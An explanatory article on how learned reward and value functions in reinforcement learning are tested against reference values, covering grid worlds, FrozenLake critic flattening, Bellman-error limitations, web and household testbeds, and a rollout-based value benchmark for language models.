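# Benchmarks for Evaluating Learned Value and Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning

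## Rewards, values and the environments used to test them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical feedback. The agent may control a robot arm, play a game or operate a web browser. Training often relies on a learned reward function, which scores what happened, and a learned value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Either function can be badly wrong even when the agent appears to perform well, so researchers build benchmarks that compare the functions' outputs with numbers they have independent reason to trust.

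### The basic terms, in a corridor of five cells

An example environment has five cells in a row. The leftmost is a pit, the rightmost is a goal, and cells 1, 2 and 3 lie between them. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The attempt ends when the agent enters the goal or the pit.

In the corridor, the state is the agent's position. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. For example, one policy always steps right, while another steps left or right with equal probability. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. In one trajectory, the agent starts in cell 2, moves right, left, right and right again, and reaches the goal. The agent observes the whole state in the corridor,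 but it may not in a simulated kitchen, where a mug could be inside a closed cupboard.

The return is the total reward from a given point to the end of the attempt, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the standard form:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

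Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, walking straight from cell 2 to the goal gives a return of 0.9, since the reward arrives on the second move. The wandering trajectory above takes four moves and gives 0.9³, or about 0.73.

A return belongs to a single attempt. A value is the average return over all the attempts that a policy might produce from the same starting point. The state value and the action value under policy π are

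$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a].$$

The action value is the expected return when the agent takes a given first action, even one the policy π would rarely choose, and follows π from the next step on. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by the probability that π picks each action.

These averages do not require running the agent if the rules of the environment are known. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, a relation called the Bellman equation, and there is one such equation for each state. For the agent that tosses a coin:

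$$V(1) = 0.45\,V(2), \quad V(2) = 0.45\,V(1) + 0.45\,V(3), \quad V(3) = 0.5 + 0.45\,V(2).$$

The 0.45 is the probability of 0.5 times the discount factor of 0.9. The solution is 0.17 for cell 1, 0.38 for cell 2 and 0.67 for cell 3.

### Reward, value under a policy, and best value

Solving the same equations for other policies gives quite different numbers for the same cells:

| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
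|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (the best policy) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Right nine times in ten | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Coin toss | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Right one time in five | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

When the coin-tossing agent moves from cell 2 to cell 3, the reward for that step is 0. The value of its new state is 0.67 under its own policy and 1 under the best policy. Each of these numbers is a correct answer to the question "how good was that?" Much of the confusion in testing learned signals comes from comparing a prediction of one of these quantities with a measurement of another.

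A state's value depends on the policy the agent follows. In the same corridor, the middle cell has a value of 0.90 for the best agent in the table and 0.05 for the weakest. Santana illustrates this with three possible trajectories from one state, with returns of 5, 10 and −5. The state has a value of 0.5 under a policy that mostly follows the third trajectory and 7.5 under one that mostly follows the second.

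The loss from a mistake also depends on the policy followed afterwards, so an action value is hard to interpret without knowing that policy. In cell 2, the coin-tossing agent has an action value of 0.60 for going right and 0.15 for going left, so a step left lowers its expected return by 0.45. If the best policy takes over after the first move, the action values are 0.90 and 0.73, and the same mistake lowers the expected return by only 0.17 because the agent turns round and walks back.

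Distance to the goal is another distinct quantity, and it does not depend on the agent's policy. Cell 2 is two steps from the goal for any agent. *G-Skill* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar count for language-model agents. It merges recorded attempts at a task into a graph and scores each action by how much it shortens the shortest known path to success. The paper describes this score as an optimistic estimate of progress, as distinct from expected utility. The two can differ greatly for an agent that rarely follows the shortest path.

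### Why these signals are learned, and why success does not vouch for them

The reward in the corridor is easy to write by hand, but few people could write a program that decides whether a travel booking is what the customer had in mind. Developers therefore train reward models on human judgements or prompt a language model to give scores. Even a reliable final check comes late. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CORD* that outcome rewards give limited credit for individual decisions. An agent that fails after thirty clicks gets a single zero, which doesn't show which click was wrong. GRPO, a popular training method, compares the returns of several attempts at the same task, but this gives little training signal when they all tie. Process reward models, which score single steps, are one attempt to provide the missing feedback.

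Solving the Bellman equations requires known rules and few enough states to work through. Most tasks of interest meet neither condition, so developers train a network, called the critic, to predict state values while the policy is still training.

A trained agent's success is not a reliable measure of how good its signals were. In the corridor, suppose a critic outputs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the three cells. An agent that always moves towards the higher number reaches the goal every time, yet each prediction is at least 0.6 below the true value for that agent. A critic that outputs 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67 for the coin-tossing agent is exactly right, even though that agent, starting in the middle, falls into the pit half the time.

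An agent can fail to learn even when nothing is wrong with its reward, as happened in *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). The paper tested reinforcement learning on text-based household tasks, with a reward for completing the goal. The agent had to compose its commands token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Its chance of producing a valid ten-token command at random was about 7 in 10⁴⁴, so exploration failed and the agent made no meaningful progress.

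A success rate measures the whole system, including parts other than the reward or value function, so it can also change when the reward stays the same. Hou and colleagues trained a small language model with GRPO on a simulated shopping task and reached 62.8% success. With the same algorithm and the same kind of final reward, but with examples from earlier attempts added to the prompt, success rose to 89.4%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, found a smaller change without any training. When they deleted the sentence telling GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, its success on web tasks rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

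### What a prediction can be checked against

To test a learned value or reward function itself, a benchmark needs a reference value, the number it treats as true when scoring a prediction. The cases in the following sections get these values from exact calculation, repeated rollouts, time labels on recorded attempts, human verdicts, or the performance of an agent newly trained on the function's output.

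A rollout is a run of the policy from a chosen state to the end of the task, and collecting several from one state requires a way of getting back to it. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026), on agents in visual game worlds, shows the procedure clearly. It restores the same state before trying each candidate action, plays that action, and lets a frozen policy choose the rest, up to a fixed number of decisions. After K such continuations the estimated action value is the average gain in game score:

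$$\widehat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G^{(k)}$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, so its random error shrinks as K grows. However large K is, the estimate still depends on the frozen policy and the cut-off. A move gets no credit for rewards that arrive after the last permitted decision. If the restored state differs slightly from the original, the average estimates the value of a different state. Whether a testbed can restore states exactly therefore matters as much as what it counts as reward.

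### Four kinds of testbed

Grid worlds extend the corridor to two dimensions. Santana uses a board of 25 cells with four possible moves, a reward of −1 for bumping into the edge and 0 otherwise. For an agent that moves at random, all 25 values converge to within a small tolerance after 74 rounds of applying the Bellman equation to an arbitrary initial guess. In a variant, one cell gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the far side of the board. That cell's value is less than 10 for the random agent, which tends to hit the edge where it lands, and 24.42 under the best policy, which returns to the cell repeatedly. Restoring a state is easy because it only requires placing the agent in a cell. However, the board is so small that a network could memorise all 25 values, and a good score here is little evidence of performance on images or language.

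ALFWorld is the household simulator from the failed exploration experiment above. It turns tasks from a 3D simulator into text games of six types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, or finding two objects and placing both. In a typical step from *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024), the agent must put a clean tomato in the fridge, reads that there is a tomato on countertop 2, and answers "take tomato 1". The text version has 3,553 training tasks and two test sets, one of 140 tasks in familiar rooms and one of 134 in unfamiliar rooms. The reward depends only on success or failure at the end, and an attempt stops after 50 steps. For the 3D version, Shridhar and colleagues also report partial completion. An agent asked to put a hot potato on the countertop meets one of three conditions if it puts a cold one there, though it would earn no reward under the end-of-task rule.

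Internally, the text game stores its state as a list of facts, such as the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, and the microwave is closed. Opening the microwave replaces "closed" with "open". A researcher with access to this list can save and reload a state, or replay the same commands from the same start. The agent's latest observation is a poor substitute for the list, because two moments with identical text could have quite different values. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the agent's location, what it is holding, a record of how items have changed, and the commands now available when it matches states across different attempts.

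WebShop, the shopping task mentioned earlier, has a finer reward. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled a simulated store with 1.18 million real products and collected 12,087 written shopping instructions. The agent searches, opens product pages, chooses options and buys, and only the purchase earns a reward:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

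The price term is either 1 or 0, and the factor in front lowers the score when the product is the wrong type. This keeps plant-based meat from scoring well as a match for butter just because both are cruelty-free. One instruction asks for waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for under 90 dollars. A pair that is right except for its colour meets three of the four requirements and scores 0.75.

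Success in WebShop means a score of exactly 1, which an agent can also earn by buying a different product from the one the instruction's writer had in mind. A simple rule that searches for the full instruction and buys the first result, without choosing any options, averages 45.6 out of 100 but succeeds only 9.6% of the time. If a benchmark compares a critic trained to predict the score with the chance of success, its predictions will therefore appear far too high. The best agent of 2022 succeeded on 28.7% of instructions and human experts on 59.6%; Hou and colleagues report 92.8% for a model of three billion parameters, on a test with 64 slots. Pages and search results are deterministic, so repeating the same searches and clicks leads back to the same state.

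WebArena most closely resembles the ordinary web. Zhou and colleagues host working copies of four kinds of site (an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a store's management pages) and set 812 tasks on them. The reward is success or failure, which a program determines from the outcome of each attempt. If the task is to post a question in the New York forum, the program finds the newest post and checks its address and text. If the task asks for information, the program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, sometimes by asking GPT-4 whether the two mean the same thing. Experts who later reviewed attempts did not always agree with these scoring rules.

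Restoring a site to a state partway through a task is hard. The sites run in Docker containers, sealed software packages that anyone can delete and start afresh, but a reset takes from a few seconds to a minute and returns only to the beginning of the task. Because undoing actions on a website is often hard, *WebOperator* (2025) explains, the naive way to return to the tenth click is to reset and replay every action. WebArena defines its transitions as deterministic, but *WebOperator* still guards against pages that behave differently the second time. It replays the actions in a separate browser tab and accepts the result only if every snapshot matches. A deeper obstacle, according to *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), is that a browsing agent's state arguably includes any running JavaScript and whatever the remote site holds on its own servers.

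*Lost in Recovery* (2026) uses an approximate check, in which a model compares screenshots from before and after a replay and judges whether an agent could continue in exactly the same way from both. This catches a missing pop-up or a wrong filter, but not a changed database record that neither screenshot shows. *Planarian* (2026) saves local and remote state together between an agent's actions, so that several attempts can branch from one saved point without affecting one another. Repeated rollouts on the web would need this capability. The original WebArena lacks it, which is probably one reason tests of reward models on web tasks have relied on human verdicts.

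## FrozenLake: checking a critic against exact values

FrozenLake is a small grid world in which an agent tries to cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. Because its rules are public and it has few states, a researcher can calculate the true value of every cell and compare a critic's predictions with it. These true values contain no sampling error and do not depend on human judgement.

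### Solving for the true values

The calculation is easiest to follow in a corridor with a hole on the left, then cells A and B, then the goal. The agent always tries to move right. The move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent slips one cell to the left. Reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. With no discount, a cell's value is simply the probability of reaching the goal from it. The Bellman equations are

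$$V(A) = 0.8\,V(B), \qquad V(B) = 0.8 + 0.2\,V(A).$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives V(B) = 0.8 + 0.16 V(B), so V(B) = 0.8/0.84 = 0.952 and V(A) = 0.762.

The same method works for any number of cells. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from one unfinished state to another under the policy, and r the list of expected immediate rewards. Then

$$v = r + \gamma P v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r.$$

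The equations have exactly one solution if γ is below 1 or if the agent is sure to finish eventually from every state. The computation needed to solve them directly grows with the cube of the number of states, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a "nightmare" for large problems. Applying the equations repeatedly, as on the 25-cell board, takes less computation. Starting from zeros, this gives cell A a value of 0.64 after two rounds, 0.742 after four and 0.759 after six, which are the probabilities of reaching the goal within that many moves.

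The standard 4 by 4 map in Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* documentation has four holes and one goal among its 16 cells, which leaves 11 cells with unknown values. By default, the agent moves in the intended direction a third of the time and slips in each perpendicular direction a third of the time. Solving the equations for the best policy gives the starting cell a value of 14/17, or about 0.82.

One cell on this map lies between two holes. An agent that tries to move up or down between them slips into a hole two times out of three. The best move is toward one of the holes, because the agent then falls in only one time in three. The cell's value is 0.53, while the cells above and below it have values of 0.82 and 0.76. An accurate critic has to reproduce steep local drops like this one.

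The equations set no limit on the number of moves. Gymnasium stops an attempt on this map after 100 moves, so the same policy would succeed slightly less often there. A benchmark has to use the same stopping rule for its reference values and the critic's training data.

### Value flattening

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, uses a critic to estimate how much credit each action deserves. In a common set-up with no discounting and a reward only at the end, an action's credit is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that action. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these predictions follow the true values within a single attempt.

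Li and colleagues trained critics on FrozenLake mazes of increasing size, using the same training configuration throughout. The return was 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it fell into a hole or used up 8,192 moves. As the mazes grew, the critics' value maps became smoother and agreed less with the true maps. They call this failure value flattening.

The paper does not explain how the true map was computed, though it could be computed from the equations above. A larger concern is that the training configuration is the same for every maze size. The number of cells grows with the square of the maze's width, so each cell probably receives fewer visits in a larger maze, and some of the flattening could come from undertraining.

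Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model that they trained on mathematics problems. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, and its value is the probability that the model will reach the right answer. Calculating this value exactly is impossible, so they estimated it by averaging the outcomes of 128 to 256 continuations from each chosen point, which leaves some sampling error. These estimates often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points in a response, while the critic's predictions hardly changed.

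In a related paper, *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a response that moves from a correct step, sin² x = 0, to the false claim that x = 0 is the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 after that claim, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Over a larger sample, the critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, where chance would be 50%. The two papers share six authors, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

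During PPO training, Li and colleagues' critic became better at separating responses that would succeed from those that would fail, but its predictions within each response came to vary less. A test that compared only whole responses would have shown an improvement.

A flat critic gives nearly the same credit to every token in a response, including the one that made the answer wrong. With a finite batch, the critic's errors change the policy's update, but they don't bias the expected update, because subtracting a number that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

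### Training the critic on fewer states

Ordinary PPO trains the critic at every token. Li and colleagues' SP³O (sparse proximal policy optimisation) trains it only at the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, plus a fourth point at 95% if the response has at least 6,144 tokens. The policy's training rule stays the same, and the critic still makes a prediction at every token.

Compared with ordinary PPO, SP³O reduced the critic's mean squared error by 36% at the 30% point, 11% at the 60% point and 21% at the 90% point. The error is computed after subtracting each response's average from both the predictions and the reference values, so it measures how predictions vary within a response and would not penalize a critic whose outputs were all 0.3 too high. SP³O trains the critic at these same three points, so the figures are weaker evidence about the text in between. The two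 critics were also scored against different reference values, because each set came from the critic's own policy and the policies had diverged during training.

SP³O also improved the policy, raising average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from PPO's 37.60% to 45.57% for the four-billion-parameter model and from 48.50% to 50.51% for the eight-billion-parameter model.

### Does the loss itself cause flattening?

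Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the critic's loss. Every token in a response has the same training target, the final reward R. Let v₁, …, v_T be the predictions and v̄ their average. Each error is the sum of two parts, v_t − R = (v_t − v̄) + (v̄ − R). When these are squared and averaged, the cross term disappears because the deviations from v̄ add up to zero:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{(\bar v-R)^2}_{\text{mean term}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(v_1,\dots,v_T)}_{\text{variance term}}.$$

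The variance term, the average squared deviation from v̄, penalises any variation within a response, even when the true values vary.

Suppose an attempt in the corridor goes from A to B to the goal, so R = 1. A critic that outputs the true values, 0.762 and 0.952, has a mean term of 0.0204 and a variance term of 0.0091, for a total loss of 0.0295. A flat critic that outputs 0.857 in both cells has the same mean term and no variance, so its loss on this attempt is lower, at 0.0204, even though its values are wrong.

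Over many attempts, it loses. The agent eventually reaches the goal after 76.2% of its visits to A, so the expected squared error of a prediction v there is

$$0.762\,(1-v)^2 + 0.238\,v^2 = 0.181 + (v-0.762)^2.$$

The flat critic's expected error is 0.190 in cell A, against 0.181 for the true value, and 0.054 in cell B, against 0.045. Attempts that fall into the hole always end in A, so a high prediction there increases the error. Wang and colleagues derive the general result in an appendix by setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero, which gives V(s) = E[G | s], the definition of the true value. With unlimited data and a critic flexible enough to represent any function, the loss that contains the variance penalty is still lowest at the true values. The split is only another way of writing that loss, so it cannot by itself explain the failure.

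Scarce data could explain the rest. Different responses to a problem soon diverge, so most partial texts occur only once in training and have a single outcome of 0 or 1. A critic that memorised its data could reduce the loss almost to zero by predicting that outcome at every token, and its predictions would then be perfectly flat across the response. This fits FrozenLake less well, because many attempts pass through the same cell and their outcomes average out.

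Li and colleagues propose a second cause. Neighbouring states in a response share nearly all their text, and the critic's internal representations of them are similar. Training at every token therefore adds up many nearly identical updates, which can make the critic's predictions more alike. In their measurements, two tokens' updates become less similar as the tokens get further apart, which supports the premise that neighbouring tokens produce similar updates.

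Their experiments on the placement of training points favour this explanation over one based on the variance penalty. Three points at 30%, 60% and 90% gave the 45.57% accuracy above, but three points at random positions gave 36.59%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Both versions apply the penalty to only three predictions per response. Either spacing matters or perhaps coverage of the end of the response does, since dropping the extra point near the end of long responses lowered accuracy to 44.10%. The regular spacing also removes little of the penalty when predictions change smoothly. If they rise steadily from 0 to 1, their variance is 0.083 over the whole response and 0.06 over the three points.

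Other papers suggest further causes of poor critic training. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) finds that problems with noisy outcomes can dominate the critic's updates in a finite batch. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) stabilizes training partly by keeping predictions within the possible range of rewards, and concludes that critics are not an inherent weakness of reinforcement learning for language models. Both papers mainly address unstable training, which can occur without flattening.

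Changing the form of the critic has helped a little, but most of the problem remains. Wang and colleagues' critic outputs a change at each token and sums the changes on a log-odds scale to get the value. With the policy held fixed, it predicted the direction of change correctly 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for a standard critic with the same loss.

### Why a self-consistency check is not enough

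Reference values are expensive outside small grids, so it is tempting to check a value function against itself. The Bellman equation must hold for the true values, and the gap between its two sides, called the Bellman error, needs no reference values at all. For a predicted action value Q, it is

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a')\right],$$

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The quantity of interest is the value error, Δ(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Q^π(s,a). Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show how the two are related. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so subtracting it leaves

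$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right].$$

Errors of the same sign in successive states largely cancel in the Bellman error. If every prediction is too high by 10 and γ is 0.99, the Bellman error is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. If each prediction is wrong by 1 in a random direction, the average absolute Bellman error is about 1. The second function therefore has about ten times the Bellman error of the first, even though its predictions are ten times closer to the true values. In general, with γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

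A constant offset can show up at the end of an attempt, because the value after the last step is fixed at zero. But in an attempt of 1,000 steps, one Bellman error of 10 among 999 errors of 0.1 raises the average only to 0.11. Value flattening is even harder to detect from Bellman errors. With no discount and a reward only at the end, a critic that outputs the same number at every token has a Bellman error of exactly zero at every token before the last.

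A critic with wrong values can also have zero Bellman error when the dataset has gaps. Suppose all rewards are zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and the dataset contains a single step, from state 1 to state 2. If Q is 99 in state 1 and 100 in state 2, the Bellman error on that step is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, although both true values are 0. The dataset contains no step from state 2, so nothing in it constrains that state's value.

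Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in simulated robots, using rollouts to estimate the true values. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) adjusts both sides of the equation to reduce the Bellman error. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) holds the right-hand side fixed for a while and adjusts only the left. The results below are for a simulated humanoid, with the value error given as a fraction of the average true value.

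| Training data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy itself | BRM | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| From the policy itself | FQE | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| From a very noisy version of the policy | BRM | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| From a very noisy version of the policy | FQE | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy data, the method with a much lower Bellman error had six times the value error of the other. The Bellman error is still useful in training. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with the value error when the data came from the policy itself and the functions they compared were trained by the same method. But it is unreliable for ranking functions from different methods, which a benchmark has to do.

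### What small environments leave open

Small environments are also useful for testing learned rewards. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave et al., 2020) is an early suite of diagnostic tasks for methods that learn a reward or a policy from human data. Each task isolates one possible fault. In RiskyPath, the agent can take two safe steps to a reward of 1 or try a shortcut that leads to the same reward half the time and to −100 otherwise. The shortcut's expected return is −49.5, but a method that wrongly assumes people can control where they end up may infer that they prefer the shortcut.

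Another pair of tasks lets the agent end the attempt early. One gives a reward of +1 at every step, and the other gives −1. Two implementations of one imitation method matched the expert on the +1 task but did worse than random on the −1 task. A third implementation had the opposite bias. If a benchmark had contained only one of these tasks, high scores caused by a bug would have looked like skill.

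DERAIL scores the return of the trained policy, so a low score does not always mean that the learned reward is bad. In its Branching task, the agent must make ten correct choices in a row, which happens by chance once in 1,024 attempts. A method that learned from comparisons between attempts did worse on this task than methods that learned from demonstrations. Freire and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because the agent has to find the path before anyone can prefer it. They compare DERAIL's tasks to unit tests in software, which are fast and precise but less realistic than a test of the whole system.

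In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used eight small environments, including several grid worlds, to study which approximations cause errors in Q-learning. They started with exact updates for every state, then reintroduced sampled data and other approximations in stages. Many of the trends they found carried over to simulated robots. The same approach could separate the explanations for value flattening. A researcher could train one FrozenLake critic on exact values, another on a very large number of sampled outcomes and a third on the usual number. If only the third were flat, scarce data would be the likely cause.

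Even a clear answer in FrozenLake might not apply to language models. A maze is small enough to memorise, and the agent can return to the same cell many times, whereas a text never returns to an earlier state because it only gets longer. Li and colleagues' explanation based on overlapping text has no direct counterpart in a maze where the state is just a position, so it is unclear whether the two kinds of flattening have the same cause. Hiding part of the grid from the agent makes the task harder but keeps the number of states small.

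Exact calculation also requires knowing the environment's rules, which are rarely known for a website or a real robot. They are known for a language model, since each new token is added to the end of the text, but there are too many equations to solve. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of only ten tokens, and each has its own value.

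## The State Value Estimation Benchmark: true values from repeated rollouts

When a task has too many states to calculate their values exactly, researchers can estimate reference values from repeated rollouts. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used this method to build the State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB) for language models. It covers mathematical and scientific reasoning, with some general questions and programming tasks. The method works in any environment whose states researchers can restore.

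### From a half-written solution to a reference value

Chen and colleagues start with a fixed language model and a set of problems. The model writes solutions, and they pick several random points in each one. A state is the problem plus the solution text up to one of these points. From each state, the same model writes n independent continuations, and each continuation earns a final reward, normally 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reference value, V̂(s), is the average of these rewards.

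The published scores use n = 20. If 13 of the 20 continuations from a state reach the right answer, its reference value is 0.65, and a critic that predicts 0.40 has an absolute error of 0.25. The benchmark score is the mean absolute error over all N states, so lower is better:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|f(s_j)-\widehat V(s_j)\right| .$$

Restoring a state is easy here because it only requires giving the model the unfinished text again. A later section covers WebShop values that come from 40 rollouts each.

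A state's value depends on the policy, so each combination of model and sampling temperature needs its own reference values, which become outdated when training changes the model.

Chen and colleagues keep only problems that the model solves between 10% and 80% of the time. This removes many problems on which almost any guess near 0 or 1 would do well, so a predictor probably scores worse on SVEB than it would on an unfiltered set.

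### The critic and the group average

The simplest predictor in the comparison gives every state in every attempt at a problem the same value, the average reward over 40 attempts. GRPO uses this kind of group average as its baseline. With 40 attempts, the average estimates the starting value fairly well, so its error at later points mostly reflects how much the true values change as a solution progresses.

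Chen and colleagues tested a PPO critic by freezing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and training a critic of the same size on solutions the frozen model had already generated. The test set has about 1,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 states. They tested the critic both on data new to it, as in the first pass of training, and on data it had already trained on. They also varied λ, which controls the critic's training target. At λ = 1 the target is the final reward, and at lower values it depends partly on the critic's own later predictions.

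| Predictor | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, on data new to it | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| Critic, on data it trained on | 0.158 | 0.152 |

The group average, which has no λ, scored 0.164. Most of the critic's individual predictions were also close to the group average. Chen and colleagues conclude that the critic has degenerated into the group average, a result that resembles the value flattening in the FrozenLake section.

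The critic shows somewhat more skill than that conclusion suggests, because it ties with the group average on unfamiliar problems using only the text it is given, while the group average needs 40 attempts at the problem. However, the critic's best scores come from data whose outcomes it had already seen, so some of that improvement could be memorization.

### Numca and Hista

Chen and colleagues propose two predictors that reuse the attempts produced during a training run. Numca treats the numbers in a solution as milestones. It reduces each state to the set of numbers written so far, then averages the final rewards of all attempts that reached the same set. Suppose 8 of 40 attempts reach a point where the only numbers written are 12 and 84, and 6 of those 8 end with the right answer. Numca gives that state a value of 0.75 and keeps it until a new number appears. If only one attempt reached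 a given set, the estimate is that attempt's reward, 0 or 1.

Numca scored 0.136 on the 5,000 states, clearly better than the critic and the group average. But this test set suits it unusually well, because Chen and colleagues selected problems whose solutions contain more than four numbers that are not in the question. Science questions, many of which are multiple choice, have fewer such numbers in their solutions, and Numca scored 0.217 on them, against 0.215 for the group average.

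Hista replaces numbers with hidden states, the vectors that a language model computes internally for each token. To compare two partial solutions, it takes each vector from the longer one, finds the closest vector in the shorter one and adds up the distances. The value of a state is then a weighted average of the final rewards attached to its k nearest neighbours among the recorded states for the same problem:

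$$V(s)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i r_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\text{distance}(s,s_i)} .$$

The choice of distance strongly affects the error. It rose from 0.142 to 0.208 when Chen and colleagues compared vectors position by position instead of searching for the closest match, and to 0.226 when they used cosine distance. Both results are worse than the group average. Taking the vectors from a different layer of the model made almost no difference.

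The full comparison uses a three-billion-parameter model, so its figures differ from those above. The last three rows show the scores a predictor would get by running one, two or three new continuations from each state.

| Predictor | Number problems | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| Critic, on data it trained on | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
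| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| One rollout | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Two rollouts | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three rollouts | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

Numca is less accurate than the critic even on general mathematics, so its advantage depends on the selected problems rather than on the field. Hista is more accurate than the critic in all five fields and roughly as accurate as two new rollouts per state, without needing to run them. Three rollouts per state are more accurate than every other predictor in the table.

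Chen and colleagues also prove that Hista's bias is no larger than the group average's, but they assume that the weights shift the estimate in the right direction and by no more than twice the original bias. This assumption is equivalent to the conclusion, so the case for Hista depends on the measured scores. In training, adding Hista to DAPO, a GRPO variant, raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points across five sizes of Qwen2.5, but lowered it by 0.4 points on one Qwen3 model.

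### How noisy are the reference values?

Each continuation from a state with true value V succeeds with probability V. The variance of one reward is V(1 − V), and averaging n independent rewards divides it by n, so the standard error of the reference value is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n}} .$$

With V = 0.5 and n = 20, the standard error is √(0.25/20) = 0.112. A perfect predictor would output 0.5, but the reference value would typically be at least 0.05 away. The average gap, from the binomial distribution, is 0.088, so even a perfect predictor would score about 0.09 on such states. The noise is smaller near the extremes, where a perfect predictor would score about 0.05 at V = 0.1 or 0.9 and 0 at V = 0 or 1.

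SVEB contains a mixture of such states, and the single-rollout row gives an idea of the mixture. One new rollout returns 1 with probability V and 0 otherwise, so its expected absolute distance from an independent reference value is V(1 − V) + (1 − V)V, or 2V(1 − V). A single rollout scored 0.223 on the number problems, so V(1 − V) must average about 0.11 there. Dividing by 20 gives an average noise variance of about 0.0056, whose square root is 0.075. A perfect predictor's mean absolute error can't exceed this, so noise alone doesn't explain the best methods' errors.

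The mixture also changes from model to model. On number problems with Qwen3-8B-Base, a single rollout had an error of 0.062, lower than Hista's 0.093 and the group average's 0.144. By the same formula, V(1 − V) averages only 0.03, so most of the sampled states were already almost certain to succeed or fail. An error of 0.1 is therefore not an equally good result on every model.

### Absolute scores, rankings and the number of rollouts

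Noise distorts absolute scores much more than rankings. The table below shows the expected scores at V = 0.5 with 20 rollouts for predictors whose true errors are known.

| True error | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 |
| 0.1 | 0.122 |
| 0.2 | 0.203 |

The ranking is correct, but the gap between a perfect predictor and one that is off by 0.1 has shrunk to about 0.03, which makes small errors the hardest to tell apart.

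Squared error behaves more simply. For a predictor that did not use the reference rollouts, the cross term averages to zero and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-\widehat V)^2\right]=(f-V)^2+\frac{V(1-V)}{n} .$$

Noise adds the same amount to every predictor's expected squared error, so it doesn't change the expected ranking. A researcher can subtract an unbiased estimate of this amount, V̂(1 − V̂)/(n − 1).

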